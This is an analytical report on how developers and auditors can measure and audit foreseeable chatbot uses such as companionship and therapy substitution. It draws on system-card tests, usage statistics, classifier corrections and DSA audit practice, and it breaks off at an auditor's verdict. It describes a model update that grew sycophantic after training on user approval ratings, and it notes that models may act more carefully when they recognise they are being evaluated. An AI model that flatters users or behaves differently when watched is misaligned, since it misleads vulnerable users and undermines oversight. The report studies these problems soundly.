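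OpenAI thought these instances seemed benign but wanted to know how such effects might develop over longer periods. It suggested that people might form social relationships with the model and need less human contact, which could help lonely people but might affect healthy relationships. It also noted that a model that remembers details about users could make them depend on it too much. It promised to study emotional reliance further.

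The system card contains no measurement of attachment. OpenAI did measure political persuasion, with over 3,800 survey participants and a follow-up a week later, so it knew how to study a model's effects on people. Its health tests were 22 text-based evaluations of clinical knowledge, such as medical exam questions, which would not have shown how the model treated a frightened person. OpenAI acknowledged that these tests did not measure the model's usefulness in real-world health work.

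OpenAI went on to study reliance, including in the voice-mode research with the MIT Media Lab. But in its account of the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its process for approving releases. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably favoured agreeable replies.

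Standard tests of behaviour showed no cause for concern, and people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The A/B results were almost bound to look good, because the test measured approval and people tend to approve of flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April something was clearly wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. It later withdrew the update. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It had left open a similar question about longer periods the previous August.

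Whether the 2024 card was adequate notice depends on whether the issue is attachment or the growth in personal advice that OpenAI later acknowledged.

OpenAI could fairly say that the observation was limited evidence. The testers were not typical users, some had been asked to look into anthropomorphism, and somebody may have said "This is our last day together" because the test was ending. The card doesn't mention flattery or count how often people used such language. It was also published after OpenAI released the text version of GPT-4o in May, so it could not have warned the public before launch. OpenAI may have known about the behavior earlier, since testing began in March.

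Even so, the card seems adequate notice that some people would become attached to the model. Such a small and untypical group of testers was unlikely to show many signs of attachment, so seeing any was informative. OpenAI also took the signs seriously enough to publish them and to say that memory could make dependence worse. That was reason enough to test for emotional reliance before the next major update, and OpenAI had more than eight months to do so before the April 2025 release.

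The card was not adequate notice of how much personal advice would grow, because it did not cover frequency of use. OpenAI would have had to learn that from its logs or from other sources, such as the growing number of forum posts about therapy. The failure in April 2025 therefore seems to reflect a failure to connect what some staff were studying with what others were approving, more than a lack of foresight. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson, as it promised to treat problems of personality and behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.

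### How system cards test for emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October 2025, gave the company's first scores for emotional reliance. OpenAI did not have the test when it released the August version of GPT-5, so it tested that model retrospectively. A separate new test covered conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. By 2026 OpenAI was also using simulated users, as described in *GPT-5.6* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, reports tests on suicide and self-harm that use a similar method. Each figure below is the share that graders found acceptable.

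| Model | What the graders scored | Emotional reliance | Delusions, psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Reply to a fixed conversation | 50.7% | 27.3% | 87.4% (intent) |
| GPT-5, October 2025 | Reply to a fixed conversation | 97.6% | 92.6% | 93.3% (intent) |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | Each reply to a simulated user | 98.9% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
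| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Each reply to a simulated user | 96.1% | 98.1% | 90.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no standing instructions | Whole conversation with a simulated user | No score | No score | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, on Claude's website | Whole conversation with a simulated user | No score | No score | 94% |

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The 27.3% therefore doesn't mean that nearly three-quarters of distressed users received a bad reply in August 2025. The scores are useful for comparing two versions on the same test, but not for estimating how often people turn to ChatGPT in these situations or how often it responds badly.

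OpenAI's scores also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. Anthropic's graders pass a conversation only if the model behaves appropriately throughout, whereas OpenAI's simulated-user tests score each reply separately. If 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in the self-harm tests were acceptable and the failures were independent, about 59% of five-reply conversations would be free of failures, close to the 60% for Claude without standing instructions. Even that comparison would be unreliable, because each company wrote its own scenarios and standards.

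The difference between Claude's two scores matters for foreseeable use because the 94% was measured with the standing instructions that Anthropic gives Claude on its own website. A start-up that builds a companion app on the model has to write its own instructions, and its app could score closer to 60%, although that figure has a margin of error of 14 points. Testing single messages would not have revealed the problem, since the same model without instructions handled 99.3% of risky ones acceptably.

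Realistic test conditions can also change which model looks best. Around November 2025, Anthropic tested its models by having them continue real conversations that older versions had sometimes handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 recovered appropriately in 91% of the conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm. In a broader set of conversations where earlier models might have been sycophantic, it recovered appropriately in only 10%, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.5 had done very well when another model played the user and tried to draw out sycophancy, so publishing only that result would have given a much more favorable picture.

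OpenAI's own measurements of the October 2025 update differ in a similar way. Unacceptable replies about emotional reliance fell by about 95% on the new automated test and, by OpenAI's estimate, about 80% in real traffic. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesired replies. The older baseline probably doesn't explain this smaller improvement, because OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 already showed less emotional reliance than GPT-4o. The gap more likely arose because OpenAI had built the automated test around its models' known failures and used the same definitions of good behaviour to train the new model. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so a score of 97% is less precise than it looks.

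Pre-release results can conflict with results from live trials. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) says the company's offline tests are close to a worst case and typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse on emotional reliance in those tests but improved in early A/B measurements. GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm score fell significantly, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesired replies in online experiments. The company released the model and said it would investigate the difference.

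The online result is only mildly reassuring. OpenAI earlier estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so a trial with 100,000 messages would include around 50 of them. Even if the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, as it did in the simulated conversations, the trial would produce about five bad replies instead of two, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

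Coverage is still uneven. The mental health part of Anthropic's September card has sections on suicide and self-harm and on disordered eating, but none on emotional reliance. In the conversations about eating, though, Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model had become less likely to promise unconditional availability or present itself as a confidant. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, emotional reliance is one of six categories in the tests for users under 18, and the model improved on all six. The card also lists awareness of being evaluated as a limitation of OpenAI's alignment tests. Tests with simulated users could have the same limitation, because a model that recognises a simulated user may be more careful than it would be with a lonely person.

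Many of OpenAI's tests also depend on earlier users, because the company builds them from difficult ChatGPT conversations. A developer releasing its first chatbot has no such conversations and would have to start from other companies' system cards, published research and a table of predictable misuse.

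## Why the figures disagree and how to combine them

Companionship accounts for a few per cent of conversations or less in developers' logs, but surveys find that a much larger share of people use chatbots for it. On Claude, companionship and roleplay together made up under 0.5% of conversations in April 2025, yet 8% of American chatbot users told Pew Research Center that they use chatbots for companionship. Both figures can be correct because logs count conversations or messages, while surveys count people.

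The figures also differ because surveys define their categories differently. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) puts the share of American adult internet users with significant emotional or social involvement with AI at 27%, but that category is much broader than Pew's "companionship", and no calculation can reconcile the two. The gap between 0.5% and 8% is easier to explain.

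### From conversations to people

Suppose that 0.5% of conversations are companionship and that every user has 200 conversations a year, a number invented for illustration. If each conversation has the same 0.5% chance of being companionship, independently of the others, the share of users with at least one in a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ = 63%

Treating conversations as independent is unrealistic, because someone who talked to a chatbot for company last night is more likely than another user to do it again tonight. The table shows how much this matters. In every row, 0.5% of all conversations are for companionship and each user has about four conversations a week.

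| Who has the companionship conversations | Users with at least one in a week | In a month | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, equally often | 2% | 8% | 63% |
| 1% of users in 30% of their conversations, everyone else occasionally | 1.6% | 4% | 34% |
| 2% of users in 25% of their conversations, nobody else | 1.4% | 2% | 2% |

The three patterns look almost the same over a week but completely different over a year. A developer that follows accounts over time could tell them apart by measuring how fast the share of users grows as the period gets longer. Anthropic's 2025 study couldn't do this because it sampled conversations at random from thirteen days, so most people appeared only once.

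In principle the range is even wider. The same 0.5% could come from 0.5% of users who talk to the chatbot about nothing else, or from every user having one such conversation a year. Real use is probably closer to the lower rows of the table, since emotional conversations on ChatGPT's voice mode were concentrated among a few heavy users.

Combining a log with a survey makes it possible to estimate how often people who use chatbots for companionship do so, which neither source shows alone. If the average user has 200 conversations a year, 0.5% is one companionship conversation per user. If only 8% of users have any, those users must average 12.5 a year, or about one a month. That rate is plausible, so the two sources don't contradict each other. The estimate is rough because it applies a figure for American users of all chatbots to Claude.

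The share of messages about a topic doesn't show how many users raise it. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* notes that only 1.9% of messages concern relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% games or roleplay, and infers that "most users treat ChatGPT as a tool, not a friend". That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from these figures. With 2.5 billion messages a day and the 700 million weekly users that OpenAI reported, the average user sends about 25 messages a week. If every message had the same 1.9% chance of being about relationships, 38% of users would send at least one such message in a week, and nearly 90% would in a month.

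OpenAI published the shares of both messages and users that showed signs of emotional attachment, so we can check how unevenly these messages are spread across users. The signs appeared in 0.03% of messages. At 25 messages per user a week, about 0.75% of users would have sent one if each came from a different user, but OpenAI found only 0.15%. Those users must therefore have averaged about five such messages a week. This estimate is also approximate, because 0.03% is rounded and the message volume dates from a few months earlier.

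### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

The shares in the logs include the classifier's errors. A classifier flags true cases at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and wrongly flags other conversations at a rate of 1 − specificity. This gives:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, a formula from 1978 that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models acting as graders:

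true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Anthropic classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as affective. It reported its classifier's agreement with human raters but not its sensitivity and specificity, so the values for those two here are invented. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, the corrected share is 0.019 / 0.79, or about 2.4%. Out of 1,000 conversations, about 24 would be affective, and the classifier would catch 19 of them and wrongly add 10 others.

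If the specificity is 0.97 instead, the estimate falls just below zero. At that specificity, the classifier would flag about 30 conversations in 1,000 even if none were affective, so a count of 29 can't establish whether the use exists. Someone with permission to read a few dozen of the flagged conversations could probably settle the question in an afternoon, because a few genuine cases would be enough to show that it does.

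The error rates also have to be measured on a representative sample of conversations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that a convenience sample can give the wrong correction if, for example, the classifier does worse on the riskiest material. Having people label a random subsample, drawn in the same way as the main sample, avoids this problem. Anthropic instead validated its labels on conversations that users had chosen to share.

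The correction becomes unstable when its divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is small. With a sensitivity of 0.20 and a specificity of 0.99, the divisor is 0.19, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the observed share moves the estimate by about half a percentage point. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also considers PPI++, a method that takes the share of cases in a hand-labelled sample and adjusts it by part of the difference between the classifier's rate in the full data and its rate in the sample.

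An advantage of the Rogan-Gladen method is that a developer can reuse the classifier's error rates for a new model if the classifier judges conversations with both models equally well. This is doubtful for companionship, because a new model with a warmer manner could make ordinary requests look like companionship, and the old error rates would then be wrong.

Counts of rare uses are the hardest to correct. If 0.15% of conversations are true cases, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 flags about eight false cases for every true one. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a language model to find pregnancy and fetal harm in police reports of car crashes, warns that the corrected count becomes meaningless when only about one report in a thousand is a true case. The researchers therefore applied the correction only to reports selected by an earlier filter, about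 78% of which were true cases. A developer could do the same with conversations, but would need to check separately for cases the filter missed.

Two other errors come from how researchers put the question to the classifier:

- They may force an answer. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. It recommends an explicit "nothing notable" option, or a separate classifier that first filters the conversations.
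- They may check each message and flag the whole conversation if any one message is positive. With a false positive rate of 0.5% per message, a conversation of 40 messages has an 18% chance of a false flag. Phang and colleagues noted this bias towards long conversations and ran a separate analysis to adjust for it. The people who talk longest are also the ones most likely to interest a study of companionship.

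### What it means to find nothing

Even if a sample contains no case of a use, some people may still use the product that way. If the true share is p, the chance of seeing no case in n independent observations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the true share when n observations contain no cases, and it is known as the rule of three.

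For a product with 800 million weekly users, even a low bound leaves room for a lot of people.

| Randomly chosen users, none showing the use | 95% upper bound | Users the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 8 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 800,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 24,000 |

These are the largest numbers reasonably compatible with the sample, and the true number could be zero. A developer that studied 300 users and found none using the model for companionship could conclude that this use is probably below 1%, but not that it is negligible.

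The rule assumes that the observations are random and independent, but 300 conversations by ten testers are closer to ten independent observations than to 300. The rule also assumes that the classifier catches every case. If it catches only one in five, the bound rises from 3/n to 15/n.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes roughly that situation. An AI judge checking conversations with agents that handle transactions caught about a fifth of the known fault patterns, and in one batch it reported no faults. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate is "uninformative about true prevalence". This is slightly too strong if the sensitivity is known, because no flags in 100,000 independent conversations would still limit the true share to about 0.015%. But developers usually measure sensitivity on kinds of cases they already know about, and the classifier may catch none of a kind that nobody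 has thought of.

The rule of three also applies to testing the classifier. If it makes no mistakes on 100 conversations known not to be affective, its false positive rate could still be as high as 3%, enough to account for all of an observed 2.9%. Anthropic's raters labelled 100 conversations in total.

A use's absence from a published list of clusters is even weaker evidence. Suppose a developer samples 250,000 conversations and drops any cluster with fewer than 50. A use that appeared in 49 conversations, or about 0.02% of the sample, would not appear in the results. To protect privacy, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially in future studies, which will hide more of these uses. Fixed categories reveal more because readers can sometimes work out a suppressed count by subtraction.

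### When a rate makes a use foreseeable

The law sets no percentage above which a use becomes foreseeable. A regulator or developer might apply at least five tests, and they give different answers for companionship, for therapy substitution and for a rare use such as talking through a delusional belief. This section uses OpenAI's figures for possible signs of psychosis or mania as a proxy for the rare use, although not everyone the figures cover would have discussed a delusion.

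| Test | Companionship | Therapy substitution | Talking through a delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use (at least 1%, for illustration) | Fails by conversations on Claude, passes by people in Pew's survey | Unknown | Fails, at 0.01% of messages |
| Number of people | Passes, with about ten million American adults | Probably passes | Passes, with about 560,000 people a week |
| Severity-weighted risk | Depends on how often it does harm | Probably passes, since some people may stop treatment | Probably passes |
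| Actual notice | Passes | Passes | Passes for OpenAI by October 2025 |
| Capability with known demand | Passes | Passes | Passes, though the "demand" comes from illness |

**Share of use** is the easiest test to apply and the easiest to manipulate, because a developer can choose the unit that gives the smallest number. The share also depends on how much other people use the model. If companionship use stays the same while programmers double the total traffic, companionship's share halves.

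**Number of people** avoids this problem and accounts for harm to individuals even when they are a small percentage of users. The newsletter Platformer called OpenAI's figures "disturbingly large in absolute terms". But with 800 million weekly users, a use that occurs once per million users still involves 800 people, so nearly every use would pass a threshold based on this number. Conversely, a start-up with 2,000 users would never reach a threshold of 10,000 people, even if half its users had replaced a therapist with its app.

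**Severity-weighted risk** is the number of people multiplied by the chance and the seriousness of harm. Suppose that 10 million people use a chatbot for companionship and one in 100,000 of them comes to serious harm. Another 560,000 discuss their delusions with it, and one in 1,000 of them comes to serious harm. That is 100 people harmed through companionship and 560 through delusions, so the rarer use deserves more attention. If the risk from companionship were one in 10,000, it would harm 1,000 people and the order would reverse. These risk rates are invented, and usage data can't supply the real ones.

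**Actual notice** means that the developer knew of the use. Its main advantage is that a dated document can prove it. One such document for Claude is the June 2025 study of affective use, which Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) described as Anthropic's first formal acknowledgement of the use. Anthropic had notice of therapy substitution by April 2026 at the latest, when it reported that people were telling Claude they could not get or afford a professional. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* discusses the company's work on detecting distress and the coordinated lawsuits over mental health, so OpenAI has notice from its users and from the courts. The weakness of requiring actual notice is that it rewards a company for not looking, a problem that constructive knowledge avoids.

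**Capability with known demand** means that the model can serve a use and people already want it. This test needs no logs or forum posts, so it can be applied before release. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* comes close to this reasoning when it states that ChatGPT "isn't designed to replace or mimic human relationships", but that people may use it that way because of its conversational style and growing capabilities. In October 2025, OpenAI argued similarly that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so a growing user base is bound to include some people who have them.

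Developers can reasonably object that this last test makes almost everything foreseeable, since somebody wants almost anything a capable model can do. One way to limit the test is to require evidence that people already use a similar product, or a human service, for the same purpose. Companionship and therapy easily meet that condition.

Treating foreseeability and priority as separate questions resolves much of the conflict. Notice and known demand are good evidence of whether a careful developer would expect a use. The number of people involved and the severity of harm are better guides to how much the developer should do about it. On this view, all three uses in the table are foreseeable for ChatGPT, and the low share of messages about delusions is no defence. A newspaper story about a rare and harmless use would also make that use foreseeable, but the developer could note it and do nothing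 more.

A low measured rate also doesn't justify a developer dropping its precautions, because those precautions may be keeping the rate low, as with romantic roleplay on Claude.

### Which evidence fills which gap

Combining sources helps only if they have different errors. OpenAI's usage data leave out people who declare an age under 18, and Pew's February survey covered only adults, so a developer could learn nothing about teenagers from agreement between the two. Two classifiers that use the same definition of companionship will tend to miss the same conversations. A survey and a log are a better pair, because embarrassment may affect people's survey answers but can't change a log of messages they have already sent.

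The best design is to survey the same people whose conversations the developer analyses, with their consent. This is difficult on a large scale. In the voice-mode study by Phang and colleagues, 4,076 people answered the survey, but the comparison with conversations covered only about 400, because it required people who had also talked to ChatGPT mostly in English.

This design is more necessary for measuring therapy substitution than companionship, because substitution depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Anthropic has suggested interviewing people after they have received guidance from Claude, which could help establish this, although some people will not know.

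| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish | What best fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's logs | What people type into one product, and how often | Why they type it, and what they would have done instead | Survey or interviews with the same users |
| Random survey | Roughly how many people say they have the use | How much they use it, and what they hide or forget | Logs or donated chats |
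| Donated chats | How individuals' use changes over months | How common the use is in the population | Random survey |
| Forum posts | That a use exists, people's reasons, and a date by which it was public | How common it is | Logs or a random survey |
| Expert and simulated-user tests | How the model responds to a use | Whether people will adopt it | Small trial, or the history of similar products |
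| Small trial before release | Common uses of the new product | Rare uses, and habits that take months to form | Large samples of logs after release |
| History of similar products | Demand that exists before the developer has any logs | How much of that demand will carry over | Small trial, then logs |
| Clinical studies and incident reports | Whether and how a use harms people | How many people are exposed | Logs and a random survey |

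## What evidence an auditor should demand

An auditor checking a developer's list of foreseeable uses should demand at least two independent kinds of evidence about each sensitive use, and much stronger proof before accepting that a use was not foreseeable. No regulator or standards body seems to have published a standard for such an audit, but auditors of company accounts and online platforms have rules about how much evidence is enough. The platform audits show that an auditor can follow such rules and still learn little about the main risks.

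### How auditors decide that evidence is enough

Under ISA 500, the international standard on evidence in financial audits, an auditor needs "sufficient appropriate" evidence. "Sufficient" refers to quantity and "appropriate" to quality, meaning relevance and reliability. More evidence does not make up for poor quality, so even a million conversations from adults' accounts are not appropriate evidence about how teenagers use a model.

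ISAE 3000, the standard for assurance on matters other than historical accounts, has two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to state a positive opinion with high but not absolute confidence. For limited assurance, the auditor does less and reports only whether anything suggested a problem. For a register of foreseeable uses, the two conclusions might read:

- Reasonable: "The register includes every use that at least 1% of users made of the product in 2026."
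- Limited: "Nothing we saw suggests that the register leaves out such a use."

The limited conclusion could be true just because the auditor saw very little.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists five techniques that platform auditors adopted from financial auditing. All five could work for auditing the use of a model for companionship.

| Technique | What the auditor does | Example for companionship |
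|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines records, documents or code | Reads the classifier's instructions and the list of excluded accounts |
| Observation | Watches staff carry out a procedure | Watches them draw the monthly sample of conversations |
| Inquiry | Questions people who know the subject | Asks support staff what lonely users write to them about |
| Confirmation | Gets evidence directly from a third party | Asks a company that builds on the model what its customers do |
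| Re-performance | Repeats the procedure independently | Draws and labels a new sample |

Solarova and colleagues object that these techniques check a system at a single moment. This is a bigger problem for a chatbot than for an accounting ledger, which will probably work the same way next month. An audit completed in March is weak evidence about a version of the chatbot that gains a memory feature in April.

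### Linking claims to evidence

Engineers in safety-critical industries such as nuclear power and rail often write an assurance case, which sets out a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument connecting them. A chatbot developer might claim that fewer than 1% of adult users seek companionship in a given month. Its evidence could be a sample of logs and a survey of randomly chosen users. The argument would be that these sources have different weaknesses and both give a figure below 1%.

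This format makes gaps easier to find. If the logs exclude business customers, the auditor can see that the argument fails for them. But the developer writes the case and can choose favourable evidence, so the auditor should also ask what evidence would disprove the claim and whether anyone has looked for it.

Even regulators sometimes don't show which evidence supports which claim. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) examines the first overview of platform risks from the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, and finds no clear mapping between the overview's sources and its claims.

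### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks every year. These risks include foreseeable negative effects on minors, public health and mental well-being. The companies must also pay for an annual independent audit.

These rules will soon apply to part of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission designated it as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and that its new duties start in January 2027. They note that the 159.1 million EU users of its search function are only some of its users, and that it is unclear whether the duties cover ordinary chat. They see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the duties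 don't cover chat, an auditor could examine how ChatGPT finds sources about depression, but not how it talks to a depressed person who doesn't ask for a search.

The rules for these audits are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). Auditors must reach reasonable assurance, a level the European Commission chose to ensure "the highest level of rigor". Several of the rules would suit an audit of foreseeable uses:

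- The company must give the auditor all the data the audit needs, including personal data.
- The auditor chooses samples without the company's interference and, where appropriate, considers minors and vulnerable groups.
- The auditor examines which sources the company used to identify risks, and whether it tested its assumptions with the people most affected.
- The auditor checks whether the company assessed the risks of important new functions before releasing them.

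The audited period begins four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the first audit report is due within a year of that start. ChatGPT's first report should therefore be due around the end of 2027.

### What the platform audits found

Nineteen services published audits in the first round, in late 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews all nineteen, and its main finding on systemic risk is that auditors mostly checked procedures. They asked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. Only X, formerly Twitter, received negative conclusions on the systemic risk duties. An auditor who took this approach to a chatbot could confirm that its developer has a procedure for listing uses without noticing that companionship is missing from the list.

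Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that auditors were reluctant to decide what the law required. In its audit of Facebook, the accounting firm EY repeated the text of the law as its criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where these existed. An auditor of a chatbot would be doing the equivalent if it let the developer define "foreseeable". Holznagel also found little sign of broad testing. In several audits, including EY's of YouTube, the auditors gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms.

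Auditors also gave no conclusion on the main risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission was already investigating those companies. They argued that the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, reached conclusions despite an investigation, and reported that X had failed to produce a risk assessment it claimed to have. X then rejected FTI's recommendations and hired BDO, which gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation. Changing auditors is lawful, and some EU audit rules require it, but a company that can replace a critical auditor with a more cautious one has a good deal of influence over the audit's result.

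Auditors also avoided judging whether platforms had assessed new features in time. According to Albert, the auditors in at least three first-round audits recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not suggest that any particular launch should have had one. This omission is serious for chatbots because features such as memory and voice can change what people use the product for.

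The second round had somewhat better results. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services. KPMG also audits platforms, so it has a stake in the subject.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Take measures against those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
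| Protect the privacy, safety and security of minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |

Most services nevertheless received a negative overall opinion, because failing a single duty is enough to produce one. An overall verdict on a chatbot's register would be similarly uninformative, so an auditor should give a verdict on each use in it.

KPMG concludes that companies' methods for assessing risk have matured. Campaign groups that examined the assessments' content are less impressed. Liberties found no meaningful change in how companies handle threats to elections and public debate between the first two sets of assessments. In *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments under the Digital Services Act* (2026), ECNL identifies five major gaps and considers the assessments unlikely to provide meaningful accountability. Both views could be right, since a company can document its procedure better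 without learning more about its users.

In its 2026 assessment, Google added risks from people using AI to think about suicide and self-harm, and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Other chatbot developers can read that assessment, so it is evidence that they should expect these risks too.

### A proposed standard

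The standard proposed below draws on the audit rules, the failings found in platform audits, and the known weaknesses of usage data. It has no legal force.

1. The developer keeps a dated register of uses. Each entry gives the use, the evidence for it, when the developer first had that evidence, and who is responsible. The register includes uses that the developer considered and rejected, with reasons. Staff can correct an entry but not delete or backdate it.
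2. The developer discloses how it drew each sample and whom it left out, such as business customers or people who opted out of training. The auditor draws at least one sample independently.
3. The developer validates its classifier separately on each sensitive use and reports both sensitivity and specificity. Good accuracy on "emotional conversations" doesn't count as validation for therapy.
4. Results for minors appear separately, with an explanation of how the developer estimated ages. If it has no usable data on minors, the auditor records no conclusion about them and does not apply the adult figures.
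5. Every claim about a sensitive use has at least two kinds of evidence with different weaknesses, such as logs and a random survey. Two classifiers run on the same logs count as one kind.
6. The developer decides in advance which events will reopen the register. These should include a new memory or voice feature, a new advertising theme, a serious incident, a lawsuit, and a competitor's report of a new use. It reviews planned features before release and other events within thirty days.

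The thirty-day period is a judgement, and a regulator could reasonably choose another. Having the developer commit to the triggers before launch matters more, because few people will want to argue after a successful launch that the new feature needed a review.

The person who owns the register should not also check it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models separates risk ownership from risk assurance, and the European Commission's study of the Code includes a detailed checklist for dividing these responsibilities.

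### Why an exclusion needs stronger proof

A few genuine cases can establish that a use occurs, but to establish that it does not, the auditor needs a search that would have found the use if it existed. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same asymmetry in tests of AI models. In that framework, one confirmed type of failure proves that a model is not robust, but passing a set of targeted tests can certify the model as a whole only if the auditor's method would eventually find any failure that exists.

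One auditing method treats an audit as a series of bets against a claim, and it can be adapted to claims about how a model is used. Suppose a developer claims that at most 0.1% of users use its chatbot for therapy, and the auditor suspects 1%. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and checks randomly chosen users one at a time. Each confirmed therapy user multiplies the stake by 10 (1% divided by 0.1%), and each other user multiplies it by about 0.991 (99% divided by 99.9%). If the developer's claim is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the auditor continues.

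Two cases among the first 179 users are enough to reject the claim:

10² × 0.991¹⁷⁷ ≈ 20

To support the claim with similar confidence, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 users and find no cases. Both calculations assume that the auditor identifies every case correctly. Even that result would show only that the use is rare. To show that nobody could have expected the use, the developer would also need a dated search of public reports and similar products that found nothing.

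Wrongly excluding a use is also worse than wrongly including one. A developer that lists a use nobody adopts wastes some testing, but one that excludes a use people do adopt may never test how the model responds to them. Developers might respond by listing everything, as they might under a compulsory list like Colorado's, so an auditor should reject a register that lists hundreds of uses without ranking them.

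### Testing a claimed exclusion

An auditor can first compare the developer's exclusion of a use with what customers saw, by collecting dated copies of adverts, app-store descriptions, sales presentations and the prompts that the product suggests to new users. The auditor should also ask which search terms the developer pays to advertise on. A company has not meaningfully excluded therapy if its terms of service rule it out but the company pays to appear when people search for "cheap therapist".

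The auditor should also test the product itself, because a company's account of its product can be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos shown to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. To test whether a chatbot excludes therapy, the auditor could open new accounts on the public app and ask for help with depression in ordinary language over several days. If the chatbot declines at first but suggests a weekly session a few days later, the exclusion does not work.

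The auditor should then ask how often the developer enforces the exclusion and what happens to users afterwards. A large number of refusals would show that the exclusion has some effect, but also that many people want the excluded use, which would make it harder to call that use unforeseeable.

### An audit finding on therapy substitution

Suppose a company launches a chatbot for study and office work on 1 March 2026 and has 10 million monthly users by November. In its register, the company lists using the chatbot in place of therapy as "not reasonably foreseeable", on the grounds that its terms forbid this use and only 0.2% of conversations concern mental health. The company and all the results below are invented.

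| Evidence | What the auditor finds | What it means for the company's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public record before launch | Research, news reports and lawsuits about people using general chatbots this way | The use was foreseeable on 1 March |
| Marketing | An April advert in which a student tells the chatbot about her anxiety at 3 a.m. | The company promoted something close to the excluded use |
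| Behaviour | The chatbot agrees to hold weekly sessions in 34 of 40 test conversations | The exclusion mostly doesn't work |
| Logs | 60 of 2,000 randomly chosen users discussed managing a mental health condition in the past month | The use reaches about 3% of users, but some may also see a therapist |
| Survey | 18 of 1,000 randomly chosen adult users say they use the chatbot in place of a professional | Substitution occurs, among roughly 1–3% of adult users |
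| Evidence on minors | The company has none and does not check ages | No conclusion is possible |

The public record is enough to refute the claim, because the company could have found it before launch. The logs alone would not show substitution, so the auditor also needs the survey.

Even if only nine of the answers were sound, the claim would still fail, because the use would exist and the company would have had ample reason to expect it. The company could fairly object that 18 people is a small number, that those who answered may not be typical, and that someone who could never afford a therapist has not replaced one. These are good reasons to treat the rate as uncertain.

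The auditor's verdict might read:

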